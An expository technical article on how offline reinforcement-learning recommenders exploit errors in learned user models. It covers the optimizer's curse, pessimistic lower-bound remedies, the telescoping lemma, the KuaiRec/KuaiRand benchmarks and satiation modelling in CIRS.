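# How Recommender Policies Exploit Errors in Learned User Models, and Pessimistic Offline Remedies

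## Training a recommender against a model of its users

A recommender system chooses which items, such as videos, songs or products, a platform shows each user. Many recommenders use supervised learning to predict from past records how a user will respond to each item, and then show the items with the highest predictions. This method treats every recommendation as a separate event, but someone on a short-video app may see dozens of clips in a sitting, and what she has just watched affects what she wants next and whether she stays. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize the total reward over a whole sequence.

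*CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to avoid training a recommender by trial and error on live users. Online training slows the learning and complicates deployment, and a half-trained recommender makes its users less satisfied. Platforms compare finished recommenders by A/B tests, which give different groups of users different systems. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that these tests take time and money and can hurt engagement. Most academic researchers have no platform to run them on.

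Logs are easier to obtain, since every platform accumulates them as it operates. A log records which item the platform showed to which user and what the user then did. The earlier recommender that chose those items is called the logging policy. In practice it is often a mix of policies. The Chinese video app Kuaishou, for example, had 15 recommendation policies running in different parts of its service when Gao, Li and colleagues collected their data. Offline reinforcement learning learns a new policy from such a fixed log, without trying any action on real users.

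The logs contain responses only to items that the logging policy showed, but a new policy is useful only if it sometimes recommends something else. A common remedy is to fit a user model to the logs, which predicts a user's feedback on any item and stands in for real users during training. The predictions contain errors, and model exploitation occurs when a policy raises its predicted reward through those errors without any gain from real users.

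### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, M = (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states. A state s is the information the recommender uses to choose the next item, usually the user's features, the items she has recently seen and her responses to them. A is the set of actions, here the catalogue of items, and taking an action a means recommending one item. T is the transition rule that leads from one state to the next. The reward r(s, a) is the user's feedback as a number, such as a click (1 or 0), a star rating or, on a video platform, the watch ratio, which is viewing time divided by the video's length and exceeds 1 when someone replays a clip.

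A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of recommending item a in state s. Its return over an interaction is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training aims at the policy with the largest expected return, J(π).

In a hypothetical interaction with γ = 0.9, the policy recommends a dance clip and the user watches 80 percent of it, for a reward of 0.8. She then watches a cooking clip to the end and partly again (1.2), abandons a football clip halfway (0.5), and closes the app. The return is 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 2.285. Another policy opens with a clip she loves (1.3) and follows it with a near copy (0.6), after which she leaves. Its first reward is higher, but its return is lower, at 1.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.84.

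A user model in her place might predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 for the same dance, cooking and football clips. With the same discount, the simulated return is 2.934, while the real return is 2.285. The difference comes from the model overrating the football clip. Training uses only the simulated return. The real return is measured later, when the policy is run with real users or in a test environment that represents them.

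### The training loop

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual two-stage procedure in *ROLeR*. First, researchers use supervised learning to fit the user model to the log until it predicts the recorded feedback well. Then they hold the user model fixed and train the policy against it. The program draws a user, the policy picks an item for that user, and the user model returns its predicted feedback, r̂, as the reward. A component called the state tracker combines the item and the reward with the recent history into a new state, and the policy picks again. This repeats until the interaction ends and the program draws another user. Each pass requires only computation, so the policy can go through far more interactions than it could with people.

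A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these simulated interactions to adjust the policy. Much of the work on this problem uses an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return still to come. After each recommendation, the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate for that state. The difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the policy first recommends item a. If the critic estimated a return of 1.0 from the last round of an interaction and the reward was 1.2, the advantage is 0.2, and the actor becomes somewhat more likely to recommend that item in similar states. A negative advantage makes the item less likely. The algorithm also uses the rewards to correct the critic's estimates.

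In their CIRS paper, Gao and colleagues add a third stage. The trained policy serves real users, and the researchers add the users' responses to the log and refit the user model on the larger log. Benchmark studies replace the real users with a test environment.

### What the user model and the state tracker compute

The user model in most of these studies is DeepFM, a neural network designed to predict whether a user will click on an item. Its input is the ID numbers of one user and one item, plus whatever features the platform holds, such as an age group or a video's category tags. The network turns each of these into an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts. Two components share the embeddings (*DeepFM*, 2017). A factorization machine captures simple combinations of features, such as this user with this tag, and a deep network captures combinations of many features at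 once. The output is a single number, the predicted click probability, rating or watch ratio. DeepFM predicts well by commercial standards. The extended version of the paper, *DeepFM* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2018), reports a live test in Huawei's app store in which a variant raised the click-through rate by more than 10 percent over a well-engineered logistic regression.

All possible feedback forms a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. The log fills a small part of the cells, and the fitted user model fills the rest. *DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward functions of earlier methods as frozen look-up tables, which training reads but never changes. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DORL, a method whose user model estimates a person's static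 interest in an item. Its prediction for a given user and item is therefore the same in round 20 as in round 1.

A recommender cannot observe a user's state directly, so it uses a state tracker to construct one from the interaction history. *EasyRL4Rec* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a code library for this kind of research, offers five state trackers, including recurrent, convolutional and attention-based networks. DORL uses the simplest kind. It takes the last few rounds, appends each reward to the embedding of the item that earned it, and averages the resulting lists. With toy embeddings of (1, 0) for the dance clip and (0, 1) for the cooking clip, and rewards of 0.8 and 1.2, the new state is the average of (1, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 1.2), which is (0.5, 0.5, 1.0). Reversing the two rounds gives the same state. Because averaging loses the order, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues replaced it with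 an attention network in ROLeR, which they found raised the cumulative reward in most cases.

During training, the rewards contained in these states also come from the user model. The policy therefore learns in a substitute process, M̂ = (S, A, T̂, r̂, γ), whose reward r̂ and transition T̂ both depend on predictions. A wrong prediction changes both the reward for the current round and the state from which the next recommendation starts.

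### Learning from logs with and without a user model

Training a recommender against a user model is model-based offline reinforcement learning. Model-free methods instead learn directly from the logged sequences of states, items and responses. They have to guard against recommendations that the log does not cover. Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) keeps the policy to choices that resemble the logged ones, while Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of choices that are absent from the log.

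The main argument for model-based methods is that data is sparse. A platform has millions of items and each user has responded to very few of them, so a method confined to recorded sequences has little to learn from. A user model can generate as many new sequences as training needs. Gao and colleagues, who compared four methods of each kind in the DORL study, add that logs contain few clear signs of what makes people leave, so a policy trained only on logs has trouble learning it. The CIRS paper acknowledges that using a user model introduces bias, because the policy also learns whatever the model gets wrong about users.

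### KuaiRec, KuaiRand and the exit rule

To measure a policy's real return, researchers need to know how a user would respond to any item the policy might choose. In ordinary datasets, most user-item pairs have no recorded response. Most of the later results on this problem come from two datasets that Kuaishou and academic researchers built to address this lack of data.

To build *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) selected 1,411 users and 3,327 videos with a large overlap, so that the users had already watched many of the videos in the summer of 2020. Kuaishou then inserted the remaining videos into those users' feeds over 15 days. This filled 99.6 percent of the cells in the user-video matrix; the rest are empty because some users had blocked certain video makers. The training data is a larger, sparser matrix from the same platform that excludes every user-video pair in the small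 one. The reward is the watch ratio, so when a policy recommends a video to a user, the test environment looks up how much of that video the user watched. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) also uses the small matrix as its dense ground truth.

KuaiRand, collected in April and May 2022, relies on random exposure rather than complete coverage. Whenever Kuaishou's system prepared a list of videos for a participating user, there was a fixed, undisclosed probability that it would replace one with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know about the replacements. Gao and colleagues kept the 27,285 users who had seen at least ten such videos, which gave 1,186,059 random exposures. Neither users' tastes nor an earlier recommender affected who saw which video in this part of the data. These exposures still cover only about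 0.6 percent of the possible user-video pairs, so researchers predict the missing responses. Yu and colleagues do this with matrix factorization, which assigns every user and every item a short list of numbers and predicts the response from the product of the two lists. They fit this model to the test data, separately from the user model that trains the policy. The reward in KuaiRand is a click. Studies of policy learning generally use KuaiRand-Pure, a reduced version of the dataset whose figures are given below.

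| Dataset | Use | Users | Videos | Interactions | Share of pairs observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | Training | 7,176 | 10,728 | 12,530,806 | 16.3% |
| KuaiRec | Testing | 1,411 | 3,327 | 4,676,570 | 99.6% |
| KuaiRand-Pure | Training | 27,285 | 7,551 | 1,436,609 | 0.7% |
| KuaiRand-Pure | Testing | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | 0.6% |

Some studies also use two older, much smaller sets of ratings, Coat (300 products) and Yahoo (1,000 songs). In the test portion of each, users rated randomly chosen items.

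A matrix of responses does not record when a user would leave, so the test environments need an exit rule that ends the simulated interaction. Gao and colleagues devised the rule, called "feel bored then quit", for CIRS after finding in Kuaishou's records that satisfaction with a video falls when the user has recently seen many similar ones. The environment compares each new recommendation with the most recent N items. If more than a set number of them share at least one category tag with it, the interaction ends and no further reward accrues. Later studies mostly use the DORL settings, where N = 4 and the permitted number is zero, so the interaction ends if any of the last four items shares a tag with the new one. Each KuaiRec video has one to four of 31 tags. The environment also prevents any item from appearing twice and ends every interaction after at most 30 rounds.

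### The four measures

The main measure is cumulative reward, the undiscounted sum of all rewards in a test interaction. These studies use it to represent the real return. Single-step reward is the average reward per round, and length is the number of rounds before the exit rule or the 30-round limit ends the interaction. Cumulative reward is roughly single-step reward multiplied by length.

Two baselines that Gao and colleagues ran on KuaiRec for the DORL study show how much interaction length affects cumulative reward. SQN, a model-free method, averaged a reward of 0.913 per round but lasted only 5.1 rounds, for a cumulative reward of 4.67. MBPO, the plain training loop with DeepFM as the user model and no safeguards, averaged only 0.770 per round but lasted 15.6 rounds, for a cumulative reward of 12.04. Gao and colleagues trained each method for 200 passes, ran 100 test interactions after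 every pass, and averaged the results, so these figures reflect the whole of training rather than the final policy alone.

The fourth measure, majority category domination (MCD), is the fraction of recommended items that belong to a dominating category. The dominating categories are the most popular ones in the training data, which together cover 80 percent of the training items. They make up 12 of the 31 categories in KuaiRec and 13 of the 46 in KuaiRand. A recommender that reproduced the mix of the training items would score about 0.8. On KuaiRec, SQN scored 0.686 and MBPO scored 0.362.

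A high MCD means that recommendations are concentrated on what was already common, but a lower value is not always better. In the DARLR paper, Zhang and colleagues treat MCD as a figure to keep within a reasonable range, since a policy can also lower it by recommending varied items that the user does not care for. Coat and Yahoo lack the category data that MCD requires. Every method in the DARLR comparison also ran the full 30 rounds on those two datasets, so only the single-step reward distinguished them.

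## Why optimization selects the user model's errors

A user model can be right on average and still mislead a policy that trains against it. The policy moves toward the items with the highest predicted rewards, and a prediction can be high because the user likes the item or because the model overestimates the reward. The policy therefore favors overestimated items as well as items the user likes. This happens even when a recommender makes a single choice, and the size of the effect is easiest to calculate in that case.

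### The highest of many predictions

Suppose a catalogue holds 100 items and a user would give each the same reward, 0.50. The user model's predictions differ from 0.50 by independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10, so each prediction is unbiased. The recommender shows the item with the highest prediction. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest prediction averages 0.50 + 2.51 × 0.10, or about 0.75, while the user's actual reward is 0.50.

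This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a paper in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three alternatives that are all worth zero, with unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and since the chosen alternative is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

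The errors need not be normal. Let μᵢ be the true reward of item i, let mᵢ be its unbiased prediction, and let k be the item with the highest prediction. Then

E[m_k] ≥ maxᵢ E[mᵢ] = maxᵢ μᵢ ≥ E[μ_k]

The first inequality holds because the highest prediction is never below the prediction for any particular item. The equality holds because each prediction is unbiased, and the last inequality because no item is worth more than the best one.

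The gap depends more on the size of the errors than on the size of the catalogue. For n equally good items with normal errors of standard deviation σ, the average gap is at most σ√(2 ln n). Doubling σ doubles the gap, but going from 100 items to 10,000 only raises the winning prediction from 0.75 to about 0.89. Shared errors also matter less, because overrating every item by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. If every pair of errors in the 100-item example had a correlation of 0.75, the winning prediction would average about 0.63.

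Differences in the items' true values also reduce the disappointment. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the figures for alternatives of unequal value and again found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. An item far better than the rest is selected whatever the errors are, so its selection does not favor an upward error.

### Rarely logged items

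With 100 equally good items, the curse inflates the forecast but doesn't harm the user, since any other choice would have been just as good. It does harm the user when the model's errors are larger for some items than for others, which is what happens when the model is learned from logs.

Suppose a catalogue has 10 well-logged items, each with a true reward of 0.60 and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 1,000 rarely logged items, each with a true reward of 0.40 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the reward is a click and the model averages past responses, these errors correspond to about 600 recorded displays of each well-logged item and 11 of each rarely logged one.

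| | 10 well-logged items | 1,000 rarely logged items |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Average of the highest prediction | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The recommender picks a rare item almost every time. The predicted reward is about 0.89, but the recommender earns 0.40 when it could have earned 0.60. On average, about 60 rare items have higher predictions than the best well-logged item.

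The loss accumulates over a longer interaction. If the policy cannot repeat an item and works down the list for 30 rounds, it shows 30 rare items with an average prediction of about 0.74. The simulated total is about 22, but the real total is 12. Showing the 10 well-logged items first and then any 20 rare ones would have given a real total of 14.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate toward the center, more strongly when the estimate's error is larger. If the analyst knew the mean and spread of the true rewards across all 1,010 items, the best rare prediction would fall from 0.89 to about 0.41 and the best well-logged one from 0.63 to about 0.52, so the recommender would correctly choose the well-logged item. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both the common distribution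 and the size of each error, and a log that covers some items poorly makes both harder to estimate.

### Measuring the disappointment in a recommender

Jeunen and Goethals (2021), in *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation*, tested whether the curse occurs in recommenders and whether pessimism removes it. They studied single recommendations, where one choice does not affect the next. The figures below come from an enlarged version of the study, published in 2022, in which they also varied the number of items.

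They used RecoGym, a simulator of an online shop where users browse products on their own and sometimes click on recommendations. A simulator makes the measurement possible because the true click probability of every recommendation is known, whereas researchers on a live platform would have to estimate it from observed clicks.

The logging policy showed products in proportion to how often the user had already viewed them, so it never showed users anything they had not viewed. Jeunen and Goethals mixed this policy with random recommendations at rates of 0, 0.0001, 0.01, 1 and 100 percent. The catalogue ranged from 10 to 250 products. Each training log and each simulated A/B test covered 10,000 users and about 800,000 recommendations, and they repeated each setting five times.

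Their user model was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. In its Bayesian form, ridge regression gives both a prediction and a variance. For a user-item pair with feature vector x, the variance is proportional to

xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

where X contains the feature vectors of the logged pairs and λ is the strength of the penalty. The variance is small when the log contains many similar pairs and large when it contains few.

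The usual rule recommends the item with the highest predicted reward. Jeunen and Goethals compared it with a rule that recommends the item with the highest lower confidence bound, a value set so that the true reward probably exceeds it. A setting α determines how far the bound lies below the prediction. They varied α from 0 to 0.45, and at 0 the two rules are the same.

They defined disappointment as the predicted click probability of the chosen item minus its true click probability. The usual rule led to disappointment under every logging policy, including the fully random one, even though the models' predictions were slightly too low on average over the training log. The overestimate appeared only in the items the rule selected, so checking average accuracy on the log would have missed it.

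With 250 products and no random recommendations, users clicked on 1.6 percent of the items that the usual rule chose, and the disappointment was 5.2 percentage points, more than three times the click rate. The lower-bound rule removed the disappointment and raised the click rate by 28 percent, to roughly 2 percent.

A method can reduce disappointment without improving the recommendations. Subtracting the same constant from every prediction could bring the average disappointment to zero, but the recommender would still choose the same items. The lower bound improves the choice only when some predictions are more uncertain than others. When the logging policy was fully random, the uncertainties were nearly equal, and the lower-bound rule reduced disappointment without much effect on clicks. The gains were largest with little randomization, few training samples and many products, conditions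 that Jeunen and Goethals regard as typical of real platforms.

Ridge regression pulls its predictions toward zero, which is a simple form of the Bayesian correction. The predictions for the chosen items were still far too high, which suggests that a single common penalty did not match how the simulated users behaved. This result also shows why the amount of pessimism needs tuning. In the example with 1,010 items, subtracting two standard deviations from every prediction leaves the best rare item and the best well-logged item almost level, at about 0.59 each. Subtracting three puts the well-logged item ahead, at 0.57 against 0.44. With 10,000 rare items, subtracting two would not be enough, because the break-even point would rise to about 2.7 standard deviations.

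A recommender that learns from live users often favors items with a high upper bound. If users respond poorly to such an item, their responses correct the estimate. An offline learner gets no new responses before deployment, so an overestimate stays in place. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) gives this reason for pessimism and extends lower bounds from single recommendations to ranked lists.

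Jeunen and Goethals acknowledge that even 250 products are few compared with the hundreds of thousands in a general catalogue, and they leave open whether their results extend to reinforcement learning over whole interactions.

### From one choice to a whole interaction

The telescoping lemma splits the gap between simulated and real return over a whole interaction into one error per round. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), a paper on offline reinforcement learning in general, states the lemma for a model with wrong transitions but correct rewards. The DORL paper (Gao and colleagues) extends it to wrong rewards, the case that matters for a user model.

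Write J(π) for the expected real return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its expected simulated return. Let V(s) be the real return that π would earn from state s onward. The one-step mismatch is

G(s, a) = E[r̂ + γV(ŝ′)] − E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r̂ and ŝ′ are the reward and next state that the user model produces when the policy recommends item a in state s, and r and s′ are the ones that a real user would produce. Both halves use the same V, so G isolates the effect of simulating one round and leaving the rest to real users. The lemma then states that

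Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …]

where the states and actions come from the policy's interactions with the user model. Gao and colleagues write the same relation as an average over states and scale the returns to match.

The proof compares a series of hybrid interactions. In the first, a real user supplies every round, and the expected return is J(π). In the next, the user model supplies round 0 and a real user supplies the rest. Then the model supplies rounds 0 and 1, and so on, until it supplies every round and the expected return is Ĵ(π). Neighboring hybrids differ only in the source of one round, so the difference between their returns is the discounted mismatch for that round. Adding all the differences cancels the intermediate returns, which gives the lemma its name.

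Suppose the policy in the previous section's three-clip interaction shows the dance, cooking and football clips whatever the user does. The mismatches are then just the reward errors, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.9. Their discounted sum is 0.1 − 0.18 + 0.729 = 0.649, which is the difference between the simulated return of 2.934 and the real return of 2.285.

A rearrangement of the lemma shows what training maximizes:

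Ĵ(π) = J(π) + the expected discounted sum of mismatches

A policy change can raise the simulated return by pleasing real users more or by leading to states and items where the mismatch is larger. The training algorithm receives only the total. Model exploitation is a gain in the mismatch alone. Some changes raise the mismatch while lowering the real return, as choosing a rare item did in the example above.

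The average in the lemma also runs over the states that the policy visits in the model, not the states in the log. A user model may therefore predict held-out log data very well and still have a large average mismatch under a new policy that visits different states. As training changes the policy, it also changes which errors enter the average. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) uses a closely related result, the simulation lemma, to compare any policy's performance in a learned model with its performance in the real environment.

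### How a wrong reward reaches later rounds

During training, the state tracker uses predicted responses, so an error in r̂ also distorts the next state. In the DORL paper's formulation, this is the only way simulated and real states can diverge, since the policy knows which item it recommended. If every predicted reward were right, G would be zero throughout. This does not account for reactions that a user model omits, such as boredom.

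Suppose that the model predicts a watch ratio of 1.4 for the football clip and the user actually gives 0.5. The tracker now holds the state of someone who watched the clip and replayed part of it. Suppose further that the policy would earn 2.0 more from a user who was really in that state, but only 1.0 more from the user who abandoned the clip. With γ = 0.9, the mismatch is

(1.4 + 0.9 × 2.0) − (0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0) = 3.2 − 1.4 = 1.8

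The reward error contributes 0.9 of this and the false state contributes the other 0.9. The effect can also go in the opposite direction if the policy would earn less from the false state.

Researchers can measure the reward error wherever they have real responses. The error from the false state is harder to estimate because it depends on V, the real return of a policy that has not yet met real users. Yu, Thomas and colleagues therefore replace V with the largest value it could have. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no return can exceed r_max/(1 − γ). Suppose that the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most ε in total, summed over all possible next states, and that its rewards are right. The lemma then gives

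|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ γ · ε · r_max / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong state can affect all later rewards, and the other because the model can make a new error in every round. With rewards of at most 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the gap between simulated and real return is at most 0.9, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. These bounds describe the worst case, in which every error shifts the return in the same direction and by the largest possible amount. However, optimizing a policy for simulated return favors states where the model's errors inflate that return.

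### Value estimates that inherit errors

The lemma concerns the simulated return itself. During training the algorithm also has to estimate that return, and the estimates can add errors of their own. Most algorithms save computation by bootstrapping, which means that they estimate the value of a state partly from their own estimate for the next state. In Q-learning, a standard method, the target for recommending item a is

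r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from recommending item a′ in the next state. The maximum over many noisy estimates brings in the optimizer's curse, and bootstrapping carries the result back to earlier rounds.

With the 100 equally good items from the first example, the highest estimate in the final round is too high by about 0.25. The targets one round earlier are therefore too high by 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If the estimates for that round have fresh errors of the same size, choosing the highest adds another 0.25, for a total excess of 0.475. One round earlier still, the excess is about 0.68. In a very long interaction, it approaches 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, so the algorithm would estimate a return of 7.5 when the real return is 5.

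In the DORL paper, Gao and colleagues describe this compounding as a source of unstable learning and divergence in offline reinforcement learning, and they expect it to make recommenders overestimate users' preference for items that rarely appear in the logs. An actor-critic algorithm need not take an explicit maximum, but its actor shifts toward items to which the critic assigns high values, which can have a similar effect.

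With a user model, if the critic overestimates an item's simulated return, the policy can recommend the item in simulation and the algorithm can correct the estimate. A model-free method that learns from the log alone has no such check on items missing from the log. But the simulated response is still r̂, so more simulation brings the critic closer to the simulated return, including any part that comes from the user model's errors.

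### Simulated and real return in the recommender benchmarks

To measure model exploitation over whole interactions, researchers need both the simulated and the real return of the same policy, preferably at several points during training. It would be direct evidence of exploitation if the simulated return kept rising while the real return stalled or fell. Jeunen and Goethals made the equivalent comparison for single recommendations. The main results table in the DORL paper gives only test-environment returns, so it cannot show how much of any policy's simulated return came from errors in the user model.

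Indirect evidence comes from comparing MBPO, the plain training loop, with a version that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each predicted reward. Gao and colleagues used the same fitted DeepFM model for both. On KuaiRec, the penalty raised the average reward per round from 0.770 to 0.892, as one would expect if the unpenalized policy had been choosing overrated videos. But the penalty also moves the policy toward popular categories, whose videos may earn more per round whether or not the model had overrated the others. On KuaiRand, the reward rose only from 0.431 to 0.437, well within the reported variation.

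Having a user model still helped, even though policies exploited its errors. Without a penalty, MBPO earned more than twice the cumulative reward of the best model-free method on KuaiRec and more than five times as much on KuaiRand. Yu, Thomas and colleagues had similarly found, outside recommendation, that plain MBPO substantially outperformed a standard model-free algorithm on two offline control tasks, although neither algorithm was designed for fixed data.

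## User models without boredom, satiation or exit

A larger log reduces the errors described so far by making estimates less noisy, but it does not correct a user model that leaves out part of how people behave. DeepFM, for example, predicts from a fixed interest and does not account for what the user has just watched. Real users may become less satisfied with a kind of item after recent exposure to it, an effect called satiation, and they may close the app. A policy trained against fixed interests loses no predicted reward by recommending the same kind of item repeatedly.

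### What repetition costs

Suppose a platform has plenty of clips in two categories, A and B, and a user's interest is 0.9 in A clips and 0.7 in B clips. Her satisfaction with a clip is her interest divided by 1 + 0.3n, where n is the number of clips from the same category among the last three she saw. If the policy always shows A, n soon reaches 3 and her satisfaction settles at 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. If the policy alternates, n settles at 1, and her satisfaction is about 0.69 with A clips and 0.54 with B clips, for an average of about 0.62.

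| Repeating schedule | Predicted reward per round (fixed interests) | Real satisfaction per round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| A, A, A, B, B, B | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The last schedule is the best possible one for this user, but the fixed-interest model gives the highest score to always showing A. Over 30 rounds, always showing A has a simulated total of 27 and a real total of about 15. Alternating has a simulated total of 24 and a real total of about 19.

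More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the logging policy alternated between A and B, and the model was trained on the user's recorded satisfaction. With enough data it predicts 0.69 for A and 0.54 for B, which is correct for almost every round in the log. Always showing A still has the highest predicted satisfaction, at 0.69 a round, but its actual satisfaction is 0.47. Another million alternating rounds would make both averages more precise but would contain no information about a third A clip in a row. An uncertainty penalty based on how well the log covers each user-item pair would not help either, because the log covers A well.

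Avoiding this error requires a user model that takes the recent history as an input and a log with enough repetition for the model to learn from. The state tracker already gives the policy the recent history, but the policy can only learn to vary its choices if the simulated reward or the end of the simulated interaction depends on that history.

### Boredom in platform logs

Gao and colleagues looked for satiation in Kuaishou's records when they developed CIRS. Their data covered one week in August 2020, in which 7,176 users made 34.2 million views of 3.1 million videos. These were heavy users, averaging about 680 views each per day. The researchers measured satisfaction by the watch ratio and by the time a user spent in a video's comments section. Both measures fell as the number of videos with the same tag that the user watched in an hour rose and, in a separate comparison, as the time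 since the user last watched one shortened.

Gao and colleagues consider their hypothesis proved, noting that even the smallest group contained 31,277 views. That size makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that repetition lowered satisfaction. The groups contained different users, and the study did not compare each user with herself. Viewing speed alone could produce the pattern. Someone who watches 50 videos with one tag in an hour spends at most 72 seconds on each, on average, so people who skip quickly are more likely to be in the high-count groups. Their watch ratios would be low even if they never tired of a category. Spending a long time in the comments section likewise leaves less time for other videos. Some confounding may work the other way, since recommenders tend to show more of a category to people who like it.

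For the DORL study, Gao and colleagues chose next-day return as the outcome because it is less tied to viewing speed. They analyzed 322 million views by 27,285 users in KuaiRand-27K, a large version of KuaiRand, and 1.09 billion listening events by 120,322 users in LFM-1b, a dataset from the music service Last.fm. For each user and day, they calculated a repeat rate, the number of views divided by the number of distinct categories (or, for music, artists). For example, 20 views across three categories give a repeat rate of 6.67. They also calculated it for individual videos and tracks.

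People who watch more are likely to have higher repeat rates and to return the next day, so Gao and colleagues compared users within groups that had similar numbers of daily views. In nearly every group, users with higher repeat rates returned less often.

This comparison removes one confounder but leaves others. Among people who watch 100 videos a day, the category repeat rate depends only on how many categories they see. Those who see few may be newer to the app, have narrower tastes, or watch in one long session instead of several short ones. The Last.fm records also don't distinguish songs a recommender chose from songs the listener chose. The same pattern on two services is unlikely to be a coincidence, but neither analysis establishes that a platform would keep more users by varying its recommendations.

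### Experiments on repetition

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers read comics from five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9. They randomly assigned some readers to one of two fixed sequences, which contained each series equally often but in a different order. The mean rating of one series differed by 0.57 points between the sequences (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), although reading took less than half an hour. A fixed-interest model predicts no difference. The experiment shows that order can affect enjoyment, but boredom is only one possible reason, since enjoyment can also grow with exposure (sensitization).

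The results of a small video experiment fit less well with boredom. Kim and Lee (2026), in *WatchLens*, had 30 students use a short-video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. For two days, the recommendations beside each video came from that video's category, and for the other two they came evenly from all five categories. One group had the same-category days first and the other had them last. Same-category recommendations raised the median watch time per session from 700 to 1,079 seconds and the median number of videos from 23 to 25. Students left the site after 2.5 percent of visits to a video's page with same-category recommendations, compared with 3.0 percent with mixed ones.

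This is evidence against the assumption in the test environments' exit rule that a few similar videos in a row make people leave. It does not rule out satiation, because the students picked each video themselves and anyone tired of a category could easily return to a feed that mixed all the categories.

Findings on variety are also mixed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports that TikTok users gave slightly higher quality ratings to sessions that differed from their viewing history (p = 0.02), though this finding is correlational. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that people also tire of novelty and that the limit varies by user. A user model with a satiation term must therefore estimate an effect that may vary by person, category and setting, and a policy can exploit errors in that estimate too.

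### How CIRS models overexposure

CIRS, or counterfactual interactive recommender system, starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. In a conventional user model, the user U and the item I determine satisfaction R directly. CIRS replaces this with two paths:

(U, I) → Y → R

I → Eₜ → R

Y is the user's intrinsic interest in the item, which stays fixed. Eₜ is the overexposure effect, which changes during the interaction. DeepFM estimates the interest, ŷ. The overexposure effect of showing item i to user u at time t is

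eₜ(u, i) = αᵤβᵢ Σₗ exp(−((t − tₗ)/τ) × dist(i, iₗ))

The sum runs over the items iₗ that the user saw earlier in the interaction, at times tₗ. The distance dist(i, iₗ) measures how different two items are, which for KuaiRec means how much their category tags differ. The parameter τ controls how quickly the effect fades, αᵤ is the user's sensitivity to repetition, and βᵢ reflects how badly the item suffers from overexposure. The predicted satisfaction is

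r̂ = ŷ / (1 + eₜ)

The two-category example above is a simplified version, with αᵤβᵢ = 0.3, a memory of three rounds and no effect from the other category.

Suppose αᵤβᵢ = 0.3 and τ = 2, and the user saw two videos at distance 2 from the new one, one round ago and three rounds ago. These contribute exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, so eₜ is about 0.13 and an interest of 0.9 becomes a satisfaction of 0.80. If both earlier videos had the same tags as the new one, the distance would be zero, each would contribute 1 however long ago the user saw it, and the predicted satisfaction would be 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. The effect of a video with identical tags therefore never fades during an interaction, which fits poorly with the field study, where satisfaction was higher after longer intervals.

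The model learns the interests, sensitivities and item parameters together from the log. On KuaiRec, it assigned higher sensitivity to more active users and higher βᵢ to more popular videos. Gao and colleagues suggest that active users have already seen a lot of similar content and that popular videos go stale sooner. But the model, like the field study, relies on observational data. If people who skip quickly also see more similar videos, the model may fit their skipping as sensitivity to repetition. The causal graph has no variable for such habits, so interpreting the estimates causally requires assuming that these habits do not bias them.

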